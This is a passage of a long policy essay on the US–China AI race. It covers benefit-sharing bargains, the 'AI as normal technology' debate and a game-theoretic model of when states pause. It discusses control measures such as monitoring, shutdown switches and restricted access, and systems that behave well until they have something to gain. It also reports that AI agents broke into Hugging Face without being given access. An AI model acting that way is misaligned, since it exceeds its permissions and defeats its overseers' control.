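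The leader could offer money instead of technology, but a single large payment wouldn't work, because the laggard could take it and keep racing. With regular payments, the leader would keep making discoveries while the laggard stood still, until the leader was far enough ahead to stop paying safely. Suppose that took a lead of five discoveries. The laggard would see this coming and start racing again when the lead reached four. The leader would expect that and stop paying at three, and by the same reasoning neither would make the deal in the first place.

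Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that this advantage matters most when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. In other cases, payments work where sharing technology doesn't.

Either side might cheat on the deal. Even if the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is doing secret research, the laggard may prefer to comply when transformative AI is distant or accidents would do serious harm. If the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can hand over technology on a fixed schedule. This preserves the deal in some cases, although the laggard can mistake a run of bad luck for cheating.

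Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, but other governments objected to a permanent division between countries with the bomb and countries without it. Several of them could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then promised to help with civilian nuclear energy, and most countries joined. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, though security guarantees from allies also contributed. Some historians doubt that the US government saw the treaty as a trade.

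The superpowers already had nuclear weapons when they offered to share reactor technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Reactors do not become more powerful by themselves, and no signatory expected the treaty to leave it defenceless within a year.

### Keeping a promise after a takeoff

A fast takeoff would leave the laggard little time to benefit from the bargain. In the worked example, each discovery has a one in ten chance of being the transformative one. The leader therefore makes ten discoveries on average before the race ends, and the laggard receives nine. If the chance were one in two, the laggard would receive only one on average.

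The trailing state's threat to rejoin the race would also weaken. A state that relied on human researchers couldn't catch up with a rival that had millions of automated ones. The leader could preserve the threat by sharing its automated researchers, but it has more reason to withhold that technology than any other.

If the leader then gained a decisive strategic advantage, it would no longer need to keep its promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that nobody can hold such a state to a treaty it signed earlier. The essay estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain this advantage. Other countries can foresee that the leader might break its promises, so they may refuse an agreement that would have made everyone better off.

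Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* suggests that the United States and China agree, before either knows who will win, that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. A government would probably prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them, which gives it a reason to agree early. The paper compares such an agreement to insurance, which people can buy only before their house burns down.

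If two governments each think they have an even chance of winning all the world's resources, and each values a quarter of those resources half as much as all of them, each should accept any guaranteed share above a quarter. An equal split would therefore be much better for both than competing. But once one of them has won, it has nothing to gain by sharing. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a bargain only after America's victory is certain, which is when China would have the least reason to believe the offer.

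A government that signs a promise early can still break it later. Justen lists the usual ways for a government to make its word credible, such as treaties, a record of keeping promises, and assets it would forfeit if it cheated. He warns that all of them may fail late in the development of AI, because a state with overwhelming power could withstand the penalties. The remaining option is to give other countries something that would still protect them if the leading state broke its promise.

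The leader could make a promise to share the benefits more credible by transferring some of them in advance. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard keeps the technology it has already received even after it loses the race. The leader could similarly hand over medical technology, computing equipment or defences against biological weapons before an intelligence explosion began. Shares in American AI companies would be less reliable, because a dominant United States could confiscate them. The leader will be least willing to make the transfers that offer the best protection, because they would work even against the leader itself.

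Shared decision rights would let other countries block the training or use of a dangerous system. A formal veto is still a promise that the leader could break, so those countries would also need some physical control, such as the shutdown switches and divided model weights in Forethought's plan for a joint project. A leader that accepted such controls would be moving towards joint ownership.

Verification could reveal a broken promise while there was still time to respond. Justen suggests small, reversible steps, with China pausing its AI programme but keeping it intact so that it could restart if the United States cheated. However, a paused programme would fall behind very quickly in an intelligence explosion. Justen also imagines the United States building AI that would refuse orders to threaten other countries, and letting those countries check this. They would have to trust the test,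 but developers cannot yet reliably test how their own systems will behave.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to abuse a decisive advantage over its adversaries. If they were very confident that it would gain such an advantage and abuse it, reassuring them would take a great deal of policy work and new technology. The paper considers it more realistic that they would be unsure, in which case partial reassurance might be enough to keep them from starting a war. Such reassurance will be least effective with people who already believe in a fast takeoff with a single winner.

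### What else spreads with the benefits

Sharing AI more widely can also spread its dangers. Dennis and colleagues mention repressive surveillance and biological weapons as possible misuses. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Resources that help new developers reach the frontier may also add competitors who feel pressure to cut back on safety tests. O'Keefe worries that a country could accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them.

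The nuclear precedent is not reassuring. Stafford and Trager cite studies finding that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, although joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

The usual remedy is to let people use an AI system through the internet without giving them the weights. The developer can then refuse dangerous requests and cut off anyone who misuses the system. Cloud companies can also check whether customers are using shared chips to train a powerful model of their own. But a provider could use the same controls to cut off a government because of how it votes at the United Nations. This makes access a poor guarantee for the country that receives it, especially if its hospitals and ministries have come to depend on it. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country could be more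 vulnerable after the leader withdrew its help than if it had never received any.

The risk is much smaller for products with a narrow purpose. A leader could share a new vaccine or a better crop without sharing the AI that designed it. That would make coming second more comfortable, but it wouldn't give a rival any more military security.

### Proceeds without power

Many poorer countries have heard similar promises. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point to global health, where countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually failed to get the resulting medicines. The United Nations called for the exploration of space to benefit everyone, yet poorer countries' share of the benefits still depends on the politics of the major powers.

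Wiaterek and Snoeij object to the word "sharing" because it can describe dependence, with a few rich countries deciding what everyone else receives. Poorer countries want industries of their own and some control over AI. They also have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, both of which use generosity to win influence. The record of foreign aid gives them little reason to expect better. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023.

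In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader sometimes shares only because the laggard might overtake it. A country with no prospect of building advanced AI poses no such threat, so a leader that shares for strategic reasons has the least reason to share with the poorest countries. Giving them money could do a great deal of good, but it would hardly affect the race to build advanced AI.

Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that countries look for other kinds of leverage. India, for example, is OpenAI's second-largest market and an important one for Google, so it might demand access to the best systems and help in developing its own. Other countries could bargain alongside it.

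### What companies and governments have offered

OpenAI's charter promises "broadly distributed benefits", and the company originally capped its investors' returns. Anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent, an arrangement that resembles a Windfall Clause. By January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI was reportedly planning to drop it to attract investors. No other company in the AI supply chain had a structure that required it to distribute profits above some threshold. Anthropic's legal form lets it weigh the public good against its shareholders' interests but does not require it to give money away. The Future of Life Institute has been designing a Windfall Trust, a fund that would belong to everyone on earth, but companies' contributions would be voluntary.

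Governments had made only small commitments by then. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 lists "shared benefits" as a principle and promises to help poorer countries with infrastructure. In 2024, the United States pledged $100 million through a partnership to expand access to AI in developing countries. That is about 1/5,000 of what the company in the Windfall Clause example would owe each year.

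American policy in 2025 dealt mainly with who could buy chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a rule, due to take effect in May, that divided countries into three groups: close allies, which faced almost no restrictions; countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia; and a large group in between. The Trump administration was planning to replace it with something simpler, and its officials had also spoken of spreading American AI abroad to counter the influence of adversaries.

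CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to help other countries use AI applications so that fewer of them would want their own frontier computing power. It also recommended building data centres with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States. Under this plan, the United States would share the benefits of AI to protect its lead.

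Such offers can still bring unlikely partners together. In January 2026, Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) treats this as a diplomatic breakthrough for AI. But neither country is a serious contender to build superintelligence first. To slow the race, an offer would have to persuade China to hold back, and China would need far stronger guarantees than a customer does.

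## AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to be extremely valuable but doubt that anyone can win it, whereas people who offer to share its benefits assume that one country might. They gave their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as similar to electricity and the internet, which changed almost every part of life but did so over decades and stayed under people's control.

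The word "normal" invites misunderstanding. A reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell admired "AI as normal technology" as a catchphrase but expected people to misread it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that in an ideal world they would have called it simply "AI as Technology". They expect AI to be transformative, comparing its likely effects to those of the Industrial Revolution, but they reject the idea of a fast takeoff.

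### Why a breakthrough is not yet a prize

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that people often lump together as "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion spreads them through society, which may require companies to reorganise and governments to change the law. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, hosted by the World Bank, split diffusion into early adoption and a slower stage of adaptation.

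| Stage | Electricity | AI in software |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Principles of electromagnetism | Large language models |
| Innovation | Electrical appliances | Coding agents |
| Early adoption | Factory owners replace steam engines with electric power | Individuals use AI to make simple apps |
| Adaptation | Owners rebuild factories around the production line | Perhaps each team has software made just for itself |

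Factory owners who merely swapped steam for electricity gained little. To gain more, they had to redesign their buildings, give workers more freedom and train them differently, which they learned to do by trial and error. The benefits barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

Obstacles slow AI at every stage of development and adoption. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a sepsis detection tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Mistakes like this make hospitals cautious. Self-driving cars took two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where errors can kill people, whereas AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against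 itself. AI also can't read much of the knowledge in an organisation because it is only in employees' heads.

If this is right, a country that builds a far better model still has to turn it into products and reorganise its hospitals, factories and ministries around them, and a rival with slightly older models can do the same. Narayanan rejects the comparison with the Manhattan Project for this reason in his conference speech *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He thinks today's models could transform the economy once people have removed the obstacles to using them, which he expects to take a couple of decades. On this view, no future milestone will release the gains all at once, so no country can collect them by reaching it first.

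### Intelligence and power

Advocates of the shared-risk framing compare the gap between a superintelligence and humans to the gap between humans and frogs. Narayanan and Kapoor think it makes little sense to rank species on a single scale of intelligence. They prefer to consider power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another of those tools, so better AI also makes its users more capable.

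"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI beats people wherever speed is decisive, as in chess, but holds that such tasks are rare. It makes two testable predictions, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, and that it will not do much better than them at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chance limits how well anyone can forecast, and the paper says that skilled teams are probably already close to that limit.

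The distinction also changes what it means to control AI. People who worry about superintelligence usually assume that a sufficiently capable system will acquire power, so they try to give it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping power away from it. A company can give an AI system access only to what it needs for a task, monitor it, make its actions reversible and install switches that stop it automatically. It can also try the system in unimportant jobs first, so that a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory.

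This is more reassuring about systems that fail openly than about a system that behaves well until it has something to gain. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such behavior as an engineering problem that AI itself will help to solve. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 although nobody had given them access, so keeping power away from a capable system is evidently harder than it sounds.

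### The races that would remain

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that arms races happen. They worry about companies that rush out AI products without enough testing, much as steamboat and meatpacking companies once neglected safety. These races happen because customers can't easily judge how safe a product is and companies don't pay for all the harm they cause. Regulation can make companies pay for that harm. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo has been careful and leads the field, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The outcome was worse in social media, partly because it is hard to prove that a company's algorithm caused a particular harm.

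"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries have even less reason to race each other to cut corners on safety. If a government lets hospitals use unsafe AI, most of the victims will be its own citizens. The paper suggests nuclear power as a better comparison than nuclear weapons. States raced to build the weapons, but there was no similar race to build reactors, and local fears about accidents held the industry back in many countries.

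The comparison works because Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, which they say involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis. That is a large exclusion in an argument about states, because Aschenbrenner's case for racing rests on what the country ahead in AI could do to its rivals' armed forces. A defence minister could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's account of hospitals and factories and still want to be first. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has ordered the forces to build AI into a range of systems and has argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no sign of such hasty adoption in civilian life.

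### No finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) address the military case and argue that the race metaphor is a bad description. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which had an obvious end when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon. Military AI has no such end. Each side keeps adding capabilities, so a lead at one point may not last.

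A country could make its lead in AI permanent only by using it to cripple its rival. It would have to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it forever, or threaten it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson call an unprovoked attack of this kind a moral abomination. They add that if politicians mean this when they talk about winning, they should tell the public.

Their other main argument is that knowledge about AI leaks, so a country that speeds up tends to pull its competitors along:

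- Google published the design of the transformer, on which today's language models rest, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google.
- DeepSeek built some of its models on ones that Meta had released, and Meta then set up teams to work out DeepSeek's methods.
- Anthropic says three Chinese companies trained models on Claude's answers, which they collected in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
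- OpenAI kept quiet about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened its chip controls. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies spread slowly. A few countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, because those depend on factories and skills that nobody has written down.

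They also doubt that AI will give any company lasting dominance in the market. Chatbots don't become more useful as more people join, the way social networks do, so being first doesn't protect a company in the same way, and customers can switch to a cheaper chatbot. Many customers care more about price, speed and reliability than about having the most capable model.

Leaks should reassure a government less the faster AI progresses. In four months, the gap between o1 and DeepSeek's reply, AI would become about 1.5 times as efficient at the ordinary pace that Aschenbrenner estimated, but about 46 times as efficient in the intelligence explosion he describes. OpenAI also gave its competitors their clue by putting o1 on sale. A company that used a new model only for its own research would reveal much less, although spies might still steal the model.

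Arbel and Tokson reply that an intelligence explosion may never happen, because returns to research usually diminish and AI will run short of hardware and electricity. China may have the advantage in electricity. Yet they concede that a superintelligence might give its owner enormous strategic advantages. They then stop arguing that there is no prize and argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, calling a race to build one "collective suicide with extra steps". So the argument they offer a government that believes in superintelligence is the shared-risk argument, which has the same weakness if that government is confident it can control the system.

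Some people who describe AI as a normal technology still want the United States to lead, but they want leadership to mean AI that is more useful, reliable and safe, as well as capable. A lead in AI would then be like a lead in medicines or cars. It would be worth having, but it wouldn't justify abandoning the usual weighing of costs and benefits. An official can accept this view without trusting China. It also leaves room for safety rules, which can help companies sell AI even though they look like a handicap when AI is treated as a race.

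### Resilience

If knowledge spreads anyway, governments can't rely on keeping dangerous AI in a few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that try to do so, such as export controls, licences for developers and bans on publishing models' weights. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

Someone who uses AI to send fraudulent emails may ask it only for a persuasive message, and that request doesn't show whether the message is for fraud or marketing. Email filters and safer web browsers can stop the fraud no matter which AI or person wrote the message. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can similarly screen their orders. A government that depends on nonproliferation becomes vulnerable as soon as one model leaks or a new method makes training cheap.

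Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They point out that programs that find security flaws automatically have far outperformed unaided people for years, and that anyone can download them. Attackers used them, but so did defenders, who knew their own systems better and could repair the flaws they found. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict encryption software and even opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later backed down, and encryption made online banking possible.

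The 2026 essay also admits that slow diffusion is only partly reassuring, because attackers can do damage with AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. A criminal can use AI against a hospital tomorrow, even if the hospital takes ten years to reorganise around the same AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at risk.

A state can build resilience without threatening its rivals. If a government repairs the software in its hospitals, other states have no reason to attack the repair work or rush to catch up. Mutual sabotage, by contrast, requires AI projects to stay exposed to attack, and a consortium with a monopoly would concentrate power to keep AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such concentration as one of the main dangers.

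"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that the two views of AI sometimes call for opposite policies. Publishing models' weights spreads power and helps defenders if AI is a normal technology, but if it isn't, publishing them could release an uncontrollable system that no one can recall. The paper divides resilience policies into those that help in either case, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, and those that might backfire, such as encouraging open models. It recommends both groups, but the second cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

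### What happened in 2026

AI has become much more capable since the essay appeared. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance jobs that someone paid for. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the jobs as well as a human professional would. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. This result is more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor than a high exam score would be, because they had complained that AI companies test what is easy to measure rather than the work professionals do.

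People who describe AI as a normal technology say its effects will be slow even if its capabilities grow quickly, so a breakthrough is no reason to doubt their view. In an interview quoted by Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan predicts that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely, and that people will keep the work of deciding what needs doing. A freelance job comes with a brief, so the client has already done much of that work. Narayanan says coding was only about a third of a software engineer's job to begin with, and the rest is finding out what customers want and taking responsibility for what the company delivers.

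The economic evidence so far mostly supports the view that AI is a normal technology. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) wrote in May that American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 per cent, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Radiologists, whose jobs the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had expected to disappear within five years, were growing in number and earning more. Narayanan says that every company he and Kapoor examined that blamed AI for layoffs was under financial pressure anyway. He also measured the reliability of AI agents, for instance whether they succeed at the same task every time. Over about two years, their accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

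Some of this evidence is thin. The original essay's best figure for AI use at work, between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours, dates from August 2024. The claims about translators are also inconsistent. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor listed translation among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but in July 2026 Narayanan said that employment in translation had stayed roughly stable.

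A deeper problem with using growth and employment to test the thesis is that an intelligence explosion would begin inside a few AI companies. These employ a tiny fraction of the workforce, so national statistics would not reveal it until it was well under way. Diffusion is also fastest at these companies, because the people who build the models also use them. An AI company can use a new model to develop the next one without waiting for outside institutions, such as hospitals, to adopt it.

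The most important evidence about a fast takeoff is whether AI can do AI research. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their writings, includes an August 2026 essay that concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In his July speech, Narayanan said AI seemed "nowhere close" to the flashes of insight behind great scientific discoveries. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi 2026) reports that a computer check has confirmed the proof, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected it in 2035.

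Narayanan could reply that AI is best at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematical proofs. Yudkowsky worries that much of AI research is like that too, since a developer can test whether a new method makes a model better. Narayanan had already partly agreed, saying that AI might greatly improve its own speed and efficiency, which are easy to measure, but not its creativity, which is harder to measure. Aschenbrenner's forecast is about efficiency, so he and Narayanan disagree less about whether the self-improvement loop can start than about how far it would go before it needed new ideas or experience of the outside world.

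The statistician Olle Häggström thinks sceptics keep changing their standards. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), he describes a colleague who told him within a week of the proof that AI lacks real creativity because it has never posed a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis.

Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted their emphasis. In 2025 they said AI research was nowhere near automating itself. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that people should take that possibility seriously, and that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. In November, shortly before the Riemann proof, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The organisation will study how likely such a discontinuity is and how fast AI is spreading. They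 still expect people and organisations to limit how fast society transforms, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

### What a government might do with this view

The normal-technology framing removes the prize by rejecting the forecast that makes it decisive. This is a serious drawback for anyone trying to warn a government about an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, AI automates AI research within about two years and the United States and China enter an arms race. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that governments should give "speculative" risks a low priority.

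Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero, and they count catastrophic misalignment as one such risk. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth until better measurements ruled out an impact. But a government might have had to build a defence before those measurements were available. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is much harder to know than electricity or the internet, which is a reason to expect fewer clear measurements.

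Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to spend far more on defences and on finding out what is happening, but an official may hear the word "normal" and conclude that nothing needs doing this year. They say Washington has done little about resilience, even where both camps agree. *Radical Optionality* warns that disagreement among experts makes delay tempting, and that delay carries risks too. LawAI, an institute that works on AI and the law, also supports preparing for a broad range of outcomes. Its argument assumes, among other things, that transformative AI within ten years is a real possibility, that nobody can yet say what such AI will be able to do, and that governments will have to oversee it to some degree. An official can accept these assumptions without predicting when transformative AI will arrive or believing that there will be a winner.

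Some people who reject the view that AI is a normal technology go back to describing it as a prize. Thompson admires the essay but argues that, if it is wrong, the first country to build self-improving AI "might gain a durable advantage" in global power. He can understand letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China if AI is normal, but he concludes that it isn't. An official who had felt calm only because AI seemed normal would have no reason left for restraint after coming to agree with him.

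Others agree that using AI matters more than inventing it, but treat its use as a contest. This isn't hard, since Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that countries that spread new technology well become more powerful. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that deployment across the economy decides who is powerful, and that China may be years ahead. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races with China, including one to adopt AI across the economy and another to adopt it in national security organisations.

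A contest over adoption is less dangerous than a race to superintelligence. It has no deadline, a country that starts late can copy what worked elsewhere, and both sides can become richer. Public trust also helps a country adopt AI, as the Stimson Center says, so countries have less to gain from neglecting safety. The exception is military use, where one side's successful adoption threatens the other.

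### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people behind *AI 2027* and Nicholas Carlini, who had brought the two camps together and wrote the first draft. The statement grew out of a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

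Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* group that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They use "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. Both groups also agree that the world would not be normal at all if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. The *AI 2027* group thought such deployment more likely than not, with individual estimates centred on 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need long experience of the real world, so no laboratory could produce it alone.

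Both camps expected daily life in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, so the ordinary economic figures of 2026 don't support one over the other. They also agreed that AI would not be able to discover new science independently by then. The mathematical results of 2026 make that forecast look too cautious, even though a human mathematician worked on the most famous of them.

The agreement on policy is more useful to a government, which can act on it without first deciding who is right. All the signatories want independent auditors to test advanced models during and after training, developers to publish their safety measures, and the law to protect whistleblowers better. They think governments should employ people who understand AI, and that nobody should give current AI systems control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Because nobody has solved alignment, they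 think developers should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They also think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can then use it.

Their last point is about the intelligence explosion. They disagree about whether one is possible, but agree that a secret one would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it. Both camps can tell a minister this without predicting when one might happen or who would benefit. They propose that information about capabilities, safety incidents and the instructions companies give their models should reach the public quickly. A government that learned of an explosion before anyone else might be tempted to take it over rather than stop it, and taking it over would be harder if everyone else knew too.

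## Whether urgency can be stated without raising the prize

Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* group could agree that governments should watch for an intelligence explosion partly because they didn't have to say who would gain from one. A minister who takes the warning seriously will soon ask who would, and if the answer is that the first country to achieve one can dominate the rest, the warning once again becomes an argument for racing.

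Game theorists have built models of this choice that show which beliefs make a government hold back and which make it hurry. The models can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but they can help someone decide what to put in a warning.

### When a state would choose to pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a moratorium. In their model, two states each choose between racing and pausing. A state that pauses stops for long enough to make its system as safe as possible. A state that races accepts a 15 per cent chance that, if it wins, its system will escape control. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure after looking at surveys of researchers. The median forecast for human extinction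 in these surveys is often around 5 per cent, but researchers give higher odds to catastrophes more broadly.

The choice depends on five quantities:

- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0, where coming second safely is as good as coming first, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control, compared with the value of a safe win.
- Δ, the capability gap, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
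- σ stands for uncertainty about the technology.
- s, the safety level, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does. If the winner loses control, both states score −C.

Skipping safety work makes a racer faster. The model expresses the advantage as B = (1 − s)/σ. Let P_lose be the frontrunner's chance of losing when both states make the same choice. The frontrunner then pauses alongside a pausing rival if

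C ≥ W(1 − e⁻ᴮ)P_lose/(1 − s) − 1

and pauses even while its rival races if

C ≥ sW(eᴮ − 1)P_lose/(1 − s) − 1.

The same formulas apply to the laggard, using its chance of losing instead of the frontrunner's. If the states are evenly matched, P_lose is 0.5 for both. The thresholds below come from applying the paper's formulas to that case.

| Assumptions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
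|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% danger | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1, 15% danger | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2, 15% danger | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 5% danger | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 50% danger | about 0 | about 73 |

Under the assumptions in the top row, two states that both pause each have an even chance of a safe win, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races instead, its chance of finishing first rises to 82 per cent, but 15 per cent of its wins end in catastrophe. Racing is then the worse choice if C is above 1.59. Since defeat scores 0 when W is 1, at this threshold the drop from defeat to catastrophe is about one and a half times the drop from victory to defeat. Someone who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction, as in the slogan "Better dead than Red", has a C of 0 and will race.

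Roussel and colleagues divide the possible results into four "worlds". Under the same assumptions, if C is below 1.59, the two states are in the world of Preemption, where both race although both would be better off if neither did. If C is between 1.59 and 8.86, they are in the world of Trust, where each will pause if it expects the other to. If C is above 8.86, they are in the world of Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

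The remaining world, Subversion, arises only when one state is ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. It would then pause, even alone, once C is above 1.35. The laggard won't join until C is above 3.56, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. So if C is 2 or 3, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

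Once C is above 3.56, though, both states pause without having to trust each other. Evenly matched states reach that point only at a C of 8.86. A clear lead therefore makes a pause more secure if the laggard fears the danger enough, but harder to start if it doesn't.

### What a warning does to the numbers

The model gives a good reason to avoid describing AI as a prize. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched states need only about half as much fear of catastrophe to pause together. If W were 0, both thresholds would be −1 and neither state would ever race.

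A speech about cures and unlimited wealth from AI can make a government more willing to gamble, because C compares the harm with the value of a safe win. If the value of winning doubles and the harm stays the same, C halves. But if people in the losing country would get the cures too, W is lower, and the speech may do more good than harm.

Greater uncertainty (σ) also favours restraint. Doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold for a lone pause from 8.86 to 2.16. In practice, σ measures how much luck decides who comes first. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one side always wins, even if both pause. Telling a government that an intelligence explosion will turn a small lead into an unbeatable one would therefore lower σ, because luck would matter less, while telling it that superintelligence is certain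 to arrive wouldn't change σ.

Warnings about the danger of racing can make it easier to justify pausing together but much harder to justify pausing alone. As the danger rises from 5 to 15 to 50 per cent, states need less fear of catastrophe to pause together, and at 50 per cent even someone with a C of 0 would just about join a pause. Over the same range, the threshold for pausing alone rises from 5.16 to 8.86 to about 73.

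This happens partly because, in the model, a racer who skips more safety work also goes faster. At 50 per cent danger, a state that pauses alone has less than a 1 per cent chance of finishing first, and it still suffers if its reckless rival loses control. If racing were that dangerous but no faster than in the top row of the table, the threshold for a lone pause would be only about 0.74. So it matters whether a minister hears that careless developers will finish sooner or only that they are more likely to lose control. The first message makes a lone pause look hopeless, so it needs to come with a way to get the rival to pause too.

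A warning about a fast takeoff can change several of these beliefs at once. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a decisive advantage and loss of control come from the same rapid leap. If so, a minister who believes in the leap may raise both W and C.

Suppose that a minister starts with W at 0.7, σ at 0.2 and C at 1. C is then above the threshold for a joint pause (about 0.23) but below the threshold for pausing alone (about 1.22), so the minister would join a pause but wouldn't pause alone. A briefing on loss of control raises C to 1.5, so the minister would now pause even if the rival raced. But suppose the briefing also explains that the winner will take everything and that whoever is ahead will stay ahead, which raises W to 1 and lowers σ to 0.1. The threshold for a joint pause is then 1.59, so the minister races whatever the rival does, even though C is still 1.5.

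Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of C has been rising since 2023 and that, if the other variables stay the same, a moratorium may be closer than people assume. But the events that frightened governments may also have raised their estimate of W.

### How far to trust the models

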